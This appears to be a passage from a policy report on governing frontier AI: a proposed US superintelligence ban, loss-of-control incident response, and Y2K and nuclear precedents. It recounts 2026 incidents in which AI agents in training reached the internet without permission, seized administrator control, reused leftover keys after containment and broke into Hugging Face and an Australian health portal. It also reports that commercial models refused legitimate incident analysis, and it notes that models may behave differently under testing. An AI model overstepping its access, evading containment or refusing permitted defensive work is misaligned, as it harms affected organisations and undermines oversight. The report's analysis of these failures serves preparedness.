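2. submit its plans to the department before development begins;
3. let the department monitor the model for dangerous capabilities throughout its life;
4. get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The second step distinguishes this bill from most other federal proposals, which begin with testing a model or reporting on it. By rejecting a developer's plan, a department could prevent a dangerous model from being built. However, its staff would have to judge the model from a description, and a new model's abilities often surprise even its developers.

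The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of abilities such as ignoring shutdown commands.

Company decision-makers, and people acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Others could be banned from working in the industry for 10 years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its charter, intellectual property and assets. The sponsors also threaten what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced and permanent dissolution.

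Long prison sentences might deter an executive from training a model in secret, but they could also make engineers afraid to tell anyone about a test result suggesting that their model had exceeded the legal limit. Protecting people who promptly report such results would reduce that problem.

### Pacing development instead

Many people in the industry want to slow AI development without stopping it. Laboratory staff called for a slower, coordinated pace in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested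 that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

Pacing would let companies keep building more capable models, with more time between them for testing and repairs. If a developer that now multiplies its training computation by ten every two years did so every four years instead, it would still reach the same models, but later. This helps if researchers can learn to control those models in the extra time. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument would want proof that researchers had learned to do so before anyone continued development.

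The Sanders–Casar bill also differs in that American companies would have to stop even if no other country did. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He argued against voluntary commitments by saying that no other industry lets companies rely on their own tolerance for risk.

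A law has a clear advantage over a pledge because it applies to all American developers at once. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and companies that privately agree to slow down together may risk breaking competition law. Congress could remove both problems without stopping development completely, for example by limiting how fast training runs may grow.

Some laboratory employees prefer the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both backed it publicly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz, speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support shows that some people who know the technology share this fear,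 but two endorsements don't show how common the view is among their colleagues.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, disagrees with them. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

### Rivals abroad and verification

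The administration's argument about China is stronger against a halt than against incident reports or audits. If Chinese developers were a year behind and American ones stopped for 18 months, the Chinese companies could take the lead.

Supporters reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control. This is convincing about superintelligence but less so about models just above 10²⁵ operations, which have military and commercial value and many of which people already use safely. Supporters add that the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Limits on chip sales could slow Chinese developers during an American pause, though they might also make China less willing to negotiate.

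It might be better for Congress to authorise a halt that begins when China accepts an equivalent one. But if the danger is as close as MIRI fears, waiting for China could make the halt come too late. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but that is far from an agreement to halt development.

Any such agreement would need inspections, since each side would suspect the other of cheating. Very large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. With 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about a month. After two years of improvements at the estimated rate, a developer could reach the same performance in about five weeks with 1,000 chips, which would fit in a much less conspicuous building.

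To verify a halt, inspectors would have to track chips as well as look for huge data centres. MIRI researchers proposed in a 2025 draft treaty that countries register and monitor even small clusters. That might make cheating much harder, but it would require far more intrusive inspections than a rule aimed at a few giant companies. A halt is probably easiest to verify in its first years, so its supporters would need to use that time to agree on a more durable arrangement.

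### Lost benefits and state power

A pause would delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using models already on the market, unless the ban on precursor characteristics covered them. But even a two-year pause would harm patients who would have been saved by a treatment discovered with a better model.

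The ban on superintelligence would sacrifice more potential benefits than the pause because it has no end date. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to lift it, even if researchers later found a reliable way to control such systems. People who think superintelligence could cure most diseases therefore have a reason to support the pause and oppose the permanent ban.

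A halt would also leave existing dangers in place, because attackers would keep whatever models they could get. Defenders would have to wait for better tools. The pause could even help the largest companies, since they could keep selling models they had already released while newcomers could not build anything comparable.

Critics on the right worry more about the government. *Bern notice*, an opinion article in Blaze Media, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but warns that a cabinet department with power to decide which systems may proceed could become politicised. It cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak as reasons to doubt federal competence, but concedes that they do not prove an AI regulator would fail.

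Politicisation is the more serious concern. An administration could approve models from friendly companies, or demand changes to a chatbot that criticised the president. The bill's expert board would advise the department but could not overrule it. Fixed terms for senior officials, published reasons for each refusal and quick appeals to a court would reduce this risk. Supporters can also argue that a few companies already hold much of this power and do not answer to voters.

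If the bill passed before Trump left office, he would be much more likely to veto it than sign it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". If he did sign the bill, he would appoint the first secretary.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban to lead her party's agenda when it takes control of Congress in January. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local measures against data centres passed in November, but that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The results therefore may not reflect public support for a pause or a ban.

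## Whether a government could respond in time

Whether a halt is needed depends partly on how fast people can react. If officials could learn of an AI incident within hours and stop it within days, emergency planning might be enough. If they couldn't, protection would have to come earlier, from inspecting models before release or not building them. The dates of two incidents in the summer of 2026 help show how fast people can react in practice.

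### The steps of a response

A response has roughly six steps, and a delay in any one of them leaves less time for the rest:

1. **Detect.** Somebody notices that a model is doing something it should not.
2. **Report.** They tell an organisation that can help.
3. **Judge severity.** Officials confirm the report and estimate how bad the incident could become.
4. **Decide who acts.** Someone with the legal power to intervene takes charge.
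5. **Contain.** Engineers cut the model off from the computers and networks it is using.
6. **Recover.** People repair the damage and make sure the model cannot return.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found problems at most of these steps. Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, there may be nobody monitoring it. There is also no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

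The RAND report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track large computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers should write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare containment measures they can use quickly.

The paper's main doubt about containment is that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, especially if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Slow detection could therefore make containment impossible rather than just delay it.

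In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses on the later steps and leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He argues that a response should still work when both are poor. This is hard to accept because he also notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI system deliberately resists human control. An accident might involve thousands of trading or power-management agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow. He recommends circuit breakers for such accidents, which are automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If the cut-off fails, the systems should disconnect by default.

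A system that resists control would adapt to whatever people did. For this case he recommends escalation, in which officials approve increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes:

| Class | For accidents | For a system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic off-switches and points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
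| 1: significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Shutdown of networks or computing centres, coordinated between countries |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Companies and governments could build many of the circuit breakers now, with fairly little political difficulty. Gruetzemacher is much less confident about the severe measures. Class 1 is designed for a system that depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, but a capable system might have spread to ordinary people's devices. Class 2 could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Leaders would need to be very sure before ordering it, and they probably could not become that sure quickly.

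A contained AI system could leave dormant copies that restart when people reconnect the network, so responders also have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. The surest methods are to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment, but both are extremely expensive.

Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for incidents from which recovery would be impossible. He recommends reducing the chance that an incident reaches that point, for example by giving every large power plant a physical off-switch that nobody can bypass over a network. He also wants governments to secure food, medicine and backup power, because leaders who know that people can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

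He suggests that officials should use a measure once the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure itself would cause. This rule is harder to apply when officials don't know whether the alarm is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that shutting down a group of data centres would cost $2 billion, and that an escaped model would otherwise do $50 billion of damage, half of which an immediate shutdown would prevent. The shutdown would save $25 billion if the alarm were real, so it would be worth ordering if the chance of a real alarm were above 2 ÷ 25, or 8%.

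Now suppose the preventable share halves every six hours as the model spreads. Officials would need to be 16% sure after six hours and 32% sure after twelve. After a day, the shutdown would prevent only about $1.6 billion of damage and would not be worth ordering even if they were certain. Officials who wait for better evidence may therefore get it too late to use it, which is a good reason to agree on triggers beforehand.

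### Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, but the events around it took more than two months. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An OpenAI team sees signs that agents in training are using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a test of hacking ability and advise that the test does not have to stop.
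- **5 July:** After an outage and a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI takes it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarts its cyber tests.
- **8 July:** Agents in the tests reach the public internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its data.
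- **19 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents.
- **20 July:** The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

Hugging Face responded fairly quickly. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI tools helped its staff spot the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, though it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

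Commercial AI models unexpectedly refused to help with the analysis, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and it now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

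OpenAI had more information but took longer to understand it. Its staff had investigated an alert two weeks before the attack, and on 5 July they knew that agents had taken over an internal service. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had detected some warning signs, and its main failure was misjudging how serious they were. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

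Containment was slow too. Three days after OpenAI took the compromised service offline, agents reached the internet by another route. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. This is a small example of the problem Gruetzemacher describes, in which a threat returns because responders did not remove all of it.

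OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. That was nine days after it had identified the source of the attack, even though it controlled the computers involved. A government would have to find and shut down models on computers belonging to many companies, some of them abroad.

OpenAI may be able to detect a similar incident much sooner with tools it already has. It says the safeguards on its public products, which it had left off during the tests, would have recognised the activity as unsafe. However, outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period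 excludes the alerts in May and June and the clean-up.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The Australian break-in happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light about two months later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. In Australian time, the main events were:

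- **19 June, 4–5am (18 June in the United States):** The agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- **10 September, 2.42am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12pm:** Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm the weakness, rate its impact as "low" and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. They take the portal offline at 6pm.
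- **19 September:** The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the incident, as do the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.
- **24 September:** The public finds out.

The government received its first notice about 83 days after the access. The 84-day figure comes from combining the American date of the access with the Australian date of the email.

Most of the delay came before anyone knew about the problem. About 88.5 days passed between the access and the portal going offline. For roughly 54 of those days (61%), OpenAI had no record of the incident. OpenAI then took another 29 days (33%) to send the email, and the Australian government took the remaining 5.5 days (about 6%).

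OpenAI might never have found the intrusion without the Hugging Face attack, which led it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. That review also found activity involving three other Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

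OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said it should have responded better.

The government's part was short, but it showed that round-the-clock staff are little use if nobody has told companies how to reach them. Services Australia has a security centre that operates day and night, yet the email waited almost 36 hours because it had gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

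Officials also disagreed about how serious the incident was. A briefing for the responsible minister called it low impact with no regulatory implications. Less than a week later, Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable" and said he had raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI. Both views made sense, because the agent had done little damage but had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. The agency used a scale designed for ordinary cyberattacks, which gave it no reason to involve AI specialists. It did not contact the AI Safety Institute until a ministerial adviser asked about it on 19 September.

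### What a reporting deadline would have changed

State laws and federal proposals have set deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days for reporting AI incidents. The time generally runs from when a company discovers an incident, so the due date depends on what counts as discovery. The table applies all three deadlines to the 2026 cases, whether or not a law would have covered them.

| When the clock starts | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
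|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: OpenAI investigates the first alert, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI finds the takeover of its internal service, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| Medicare: OpenAI has recorded the incident, 12 August | 13 August | 15 August | 27 August |

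If discovery is dated to 20 July, no reporting deadline could have helped Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so even the strictest deadline would have brought the news only slightly sooner.

If the clock had started on 27 June instead, a 72-hour limit would have given officials a warning 11 days before the attack, while a 15-day limit would have expired in the middle of it. But on 27 June the agents were still inside OpenAI's systems and nobody outside had been harmed, so a reporting law would have had to cover this kind of near miss, and OpenAI's staff would have had to recognise it as one. Officials would also have had to use the warning well, for example by persuading OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

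In the Medicare case, the limits would have brought the notice forward by 28, 26 or 14 days. That would have let Services Australia close the weakness sooner, before someone else could use it. But the agent had finished its work in June. Even with a 24-hour limit, the government would have received the notice 55 days after the access.

The delay before a government hears about an incident is the time someone takes to notice it plus the time they take to report it. In this case, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours would save 14 days, while noticing the access in half the time would save 27. A deadline matters most when a company already knows about a danger and has a reason to keep quiet. To notice incidents sooner, companies have to monitor their agents better, including those in training.

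### Companies that plan alone

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it and OpenAI each had evidence the other needed. OpenAI first asked whether it was a victim, and the two companies did not work out until 20 July that they were investigating the same event.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this kind of problem is built into the way companies plan. The big developers' safety policies specify which test results will trigger stricter protections and who inside the company decides. They include much less about how the company would work with competitors, cloud providers and the government once prevention had failed. For example, they do not cover how to handle a model that escapes but fails to make itself more capable.

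As with other shared preparations, no single company has much reason to pay for this, and uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, people stopped investing enough to avoid a disaster when they did not know where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes. AI companies disagree about where the danger point for AI is and do not know how their rivals would react to it.

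Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger action, the steps they would take and the resources they would use. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, while those that ignored their own triggers could lose a financial bond.

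A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises. If every developer had filed a plan to check its own agents whenever someone reported an AI attack of unknown origin, OpenAI might have found the connection on 16 or 17 July instead of 20 July. Finding it earlier would have helped if the attack had still been going on, but would not have prevented it.

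The registry could also fail. Mengesha warns that companies may file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Exercises would expose some of these plans if companies had to carry them out and not just describe them.

### Who would take the call

A reporting system, including the one the Super Intelligence Force is designing, needs people who can understand a report at any hour. Keeping one person on duty all week takes 168 hours, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Leave and training raise that to at least five. A desk that always has one specialist each in cyberattacks, biological threats and the behaviour of frontier models would therefore need about 15 people.

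At an assumed $250,000 each, those 15 people would cost $3.75 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's $10 million allocation. The centre has also already lost staff. It could spend less by keeping specialists on call at home, as many hospitals do, but it would still need enough of them to share nights and weekends.

CISA is much larger and is the more realistic place for an emergency desk. In September 2025, however, the Department of Homeland Security expected to keep only 889 of CISA's 2,540 employees at work during a government shutdown. Those figures are more than a year old, but a shutdown would still leave CISA with perhaps a third of its usual staff to handle an AI incident. The jobs at any emergency desk should therefore be among those that continue when funding lapses.

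### How to find out

The two timelines are not enough to determine whether a government could respond in time. Both incidents caused limited damage, and the agents were trying to complete assigned tasks and had no known plan to stay free. The companies and governments were also dealing with something new, and some of their mistakes are easy to correct.

Existing exercises test part of the sequence. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, for example, simulate a meeting of senior national security officials who must recommend how the United States should respond to an AI crisis. The exercises test judgement and decision-making well, but participants receive the scenario at the start, so the exercises don't test whether the news would have reached them in time.

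An unannounced drill would better test whether a government could respond in time. A developer's managers could let a harmless test agent move from its closed environment to servers set aside for the drill, without telling the on-call staff. Observers would record when someone noticed, when the government heard, when an official with the power to act took charge, and when the cloud provider had disconnected every copy. Separately, researchers at CAISI or AISI could measure how long frontier models take to copy themselves and gain more computing power in a sealed simulation. Planning is enough only if the whole response reliably takes less time than the models need to copy themselves and gain that computing power.

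"Reliably" is a demanding standard. If each of the first five steps finishes on time in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the whole sequence finishes on time in only about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). A government would also need 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the system fails less than one time in ten. It could run detection drills every week and the full exercise, with cloud providers and officials, a few times a year.

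The government would learn more from a failed drill than from a successful one. If the agencies could not catch a harmless agent that made no effort to hide, they would have little chance of catching a capable model that tried to, and the case for binding limits on development would become much stronger. If they did catch the agent, they would have shown that they can handle accidents like those of 2026. MIRI could still object that a superintelligent system would wait to act until nobody could stop it, which no safe drill can test.

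## What Y2K, nuclear power and COVID-19 show

Somebody has to run drills like these, fix the problems they reveal and persuade or force companies to take part. The Super Intelligence Force is temporary and relies mostly on persuasion, while supporters of a regulator want a permanent agency that can give orders. The US government has used both approaches. It dealt with the year 2000 computer problem through a temporary council and regulates nuclear power through a permanent commission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it changed the lead agency partway through the response.

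### A council without regulatory power

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. This was the Y2K problem, and nobody knew how many payments, flights or power stations it would disrupt.

The government started slowly. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that in May 1997 only 21% of the most important systems in the 24 major departments and agencies were ready. That November, Senator Robert Bennett urged President Bill Clinton to appoint a Y2K "czar". Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998 and chose John Koskinen to lead it.

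Clinton's order, *Year 2000 Conversion* (White House, 1998), gave Koskinen oversight of federal agencies' repairs and let him call on their staff. He and the budget office had to report to Clinton at least once a quarter. Each department had to send a representative senior enough to commit its resources, so members could make decisions in the meeting. But the order gave him no power over private companies. It directed agencies to "cooperate with" the operators of banks, telephone networks and power plants.

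The Council reached those companies through their trade associations. According to GAO, the Council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering one part of the economy and led by one or more federal agencies. The Energy Department, for example, worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body. The groups formed partnerships with over 250 organisations.

Companies also checked one another's readiness, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Telephone companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed the telephone companies, and the power industry assessed both. Once they began publishing the results, no industry could treat its readiness as a private matter.

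Publicity also put pressure on the government. The budget office collected quarterly progress reports from agencies, and a House subcommittee graded the agencies on report cards. The Energy Department said the grades got its senior managers' attention. The Council published its own assessments of industry and ran a telephone line that took about 15,000 calls a month. The Council worried that people would overreact, but decided they would behave sensibly if they had information they trusted. After the Council's fourth and last report, Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*.

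Agencies also needed programmers, so the Office of Personnel Management let them rehire retired federal employees without the usual pay cut and offer retention bonuses of up to 10% of salary, or 25% with the office's approval. Scott Kupor, who runs the office today, is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so the Force could try similar measures for AI specialists.

### The 1998 disclosure law

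Many companies were reluctant to discuss their problems at first. They feared that customers might sue if a statement about a product turned out to be wrong, and that sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law.

Congress addressed both fears in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998. The Act generally barred people suing a company from using its readiness disclosures as evidence against it, except in certain contract claims or where a court found bad faith, fraud or unreasonableness, according to FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Information & Readiness Disclosure Act*. It also contained a narrow antitrust exemption, which ended on 14 July 2001.

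The Council credited the law with making companies more open. Several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences on the faults they had found and how to test for them.

AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet. A law like this could protect a company that warns its rivals about a new way for models to escape from tests. The existing law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection, but Congress did not write it with escaped models in mind. A new law would need to exclude companies that use a disclosure to hide negligence.

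### The night of the date change

Clinton created the Information Coordination Center in June 1999 through the White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). About 175 to 200 people worked there. Every sector of the economy started as "green", and contributors reported only incidents that might turn it "yellow" (caution) or "red" (significant disruption). Eleven private organisations supplied information about their industries.

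The centre could not make decisions itself, but many of the people in the room were senior officials of agencies that could, which would have saved time in a crisis. The organisers had started late, and their reporting system had problems during an exercise in December, weeks before the real event. FEMA had about 800 employees on duty. The Senate Special Committee says it was the first time that emergency managers in all 50 states had been at work at the same time, and in direct contact with FEMA, in anticipation of a single hazard.

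This is a useful model for the AI reporting desk that the Force is designing because it brought company information and government authority into one place before anything had gone wrong. But it needed to run at full strength for only a few days around a date everyone knew.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K. The federal government's share was roughly $8.5 billion. Consultants' estimates of the national total ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion.

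Very little went wrong when the year changed to 2000. The ground station for a military intelligence satellite system failed and was fully working again on 3 January. At eight sites, a system that warns air traffic controllers about dangerous winds stopped for about two hours, which could have been serious in bad weather. Contractors for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

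Sceptics took the quiet night as a sign that the country had wasted much of the money. Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person and had no disaster either. Experts had also badly overestimated the danger from embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%.

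The Senate committee maintained that the spending was necessary. It argued that:

- other countries had fewer computers, and less complicated ones;
- countries that started late could copy American methods and repair tools;
- multinational companies had fixed systems in the countries where they operated;
- many organisations abroad switched to manual operation or had extra staff ready.

It also doubted the official figures from abroad. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many.

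The committee was judging an effort it had promoted, so its verdict is not independent. Even so, the case for repairing software is good. A program that calculates a pension from the wrong century will give the wrong answer until someone fixes it. By December 1999, federal agencies had raised their readiness from 21% to 99.9%. The spending on embedded chips is much harder to defend with hindsight, though officials had only the early estimates when they had to decide. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was necessary, because no comparable country left its computers unrepaired.

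An AI programme would face the same argument if it worked. Voters who see no catastrophe may conclude there was never any danger. Officials could defend the programme better if they published the near misses it had caught, with enough detail for outsiders to judge what would otherwise have happened.

### Why persuasion worked for Y2K

Y2K is the best precedent for voluntary coordination led by the White House. A small council with no power over companies helped organise repairs across the economy in under two years, and the Senate committee thought new top-down regulation would have been too slow.

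The committee relied mostly on persuasion, but it made an exception for industries that already had strong regulators. In finance, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. AI has no equivalent regulator, and the administration has not disclosed a budget for the Force.

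The Council also had more time and attention than the Force. GAO called leaders' "undivided attention" to Y2K a pivotal factor in the effort's success. Jay Clayton has to lead the Force while overseeing the intelligence agencies. The Council closed on 31 March 2000, according to The IT Law Wiki. It had run for almost 26 months, more than six times as long as the Force's 120 days.

Y2K differs most from AI in having a known deadline and a known cause. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to test a repair, and the program would not behave differently because it was being tested. A company that did nothing risked failures in its own billing and payroll. An AI developer has no fixed date to work towards and may not know which behaviour it needs to fix. It can also profit from releasing a model early while other people bear most of the risk.

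The end of the Council also left a gap. In September 2000, GAO suggested that Congress create a permanent chief information officer for the federal government, partly to keep up the attention that Y2K had received. Congress largely did this in a law of 17 December 2002, and the new office opened on 17 April 2003, according to GAO. That was just over three years after the Council closed, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

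### Three Mile Island

Many supporters of AI regulation have in mind a permanent body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and the people who operate them. The NRC was four years old when its emergency arrangements failed in their first major test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut the flow of replacement water, so part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation reached the public, but officials outside the plant struggled to decide what people should do.

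Two days into the accident, NRC staff misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. Governor Dick Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area, far more than he had advised to leave. County officials had planned for a five-mile evacuation but suddenly had to prepare for 10 miles, then 20.

The NRC already had binding powers, but it had licensed plants without requiring an approved state emergency plan. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that people in the industry and at the NRC had come to believe that the plants were safe enough. That belief led a permanent regulator to neglect emergency planning, much as it might lead a company to do so.

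### Plans as a condition of a licence

In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter put FEMA in charge of emergency planning outside nuclear plants. The NRC published new rules in August 1980. From that November, it could issue an operating licence only if it found "reasonable assurance" that people could and would take adequate protective measures in a radiological emergency. The system now works as follows:

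1. The company writes an emergency plan for the plant and arranges how it will warn state and local governments.
2. Those governments plan for two zones. Within about 10 miles of the plant, they prepare to evacuate people or keep them indoors. Within about 50 miles, they prepare to keep contaminated food and water from reaching the public.
3. FEMA reviews the state and local plans and tells the NRC whether they are adequate and workable.
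4. The company and the governments hold a full exercise at least every two years. FEMA evaluates the part outside the plant and the NRC the part inside.
5. The NRC makes the final decision. If it finds serious weaknesses at a working plant and nobody corrects them within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down.

Companies also have to sort emergencies into four levels, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". They must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of having evidence that the plant has reached an agreed trigger, and to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring it.

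AI reporting laws could borrow from the nuclear rules, which start the clock at an observable sign, such as an instrument reading, rather than at a company's "discovery" of an incident. An AI law could start it, for example, when a model being tested connects to a computer outside its closed environment. Mengesha warns that AI incidents will be harder to classify than nuclear ones, because a cyberattack may turn into a biosafety problem and an escaped model may do nothing obviously harmful for a while. Clear triggers would still help with the simpler cases.

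It is hard to know how well the nuclear plans would work, because no American plant has since had an accident that called for a large evacuation. In 2003 James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, led a review for New York State that found that the plans around the Indian Point plant were inadequate. Nearby counties declined to certify that their plans were up to date. FEMA still found "reasonable assurance" that the plans would protect the public, and the plant ran until 2021. The 10-mile zone may also be too small for the worst accidents. When reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the US government advised Americans to stay 50 miles away.

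### Shoreham

Shoreham shows how much difference the new licence condition could make. The Long Island Lighting Company built the plant on the north shore of Long Island, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, and spent more than $5 billion on it. After Three Mile Island, many residents doubted they could evacuate in an emergency, because the main roads off the island run west through New York City.

In February 1983, the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15–1 that a safe evacuation was impossible. The county refused to adopt a plan or take part in one, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

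The company tried to do without them by writing its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and carry out other emergency work. In 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to do the work of the police.

The federal government then tried to get around the refusal. In 1987, the NRC changed its rules so it could approve a company's plan without local cooperation, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency. In November 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed an order that let FEMA help with planning where state or local governments refused.

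The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, two months after the company had agreed to transfer the plant to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham had run only at low power for tests, and workers finished dismantling it in 1994.

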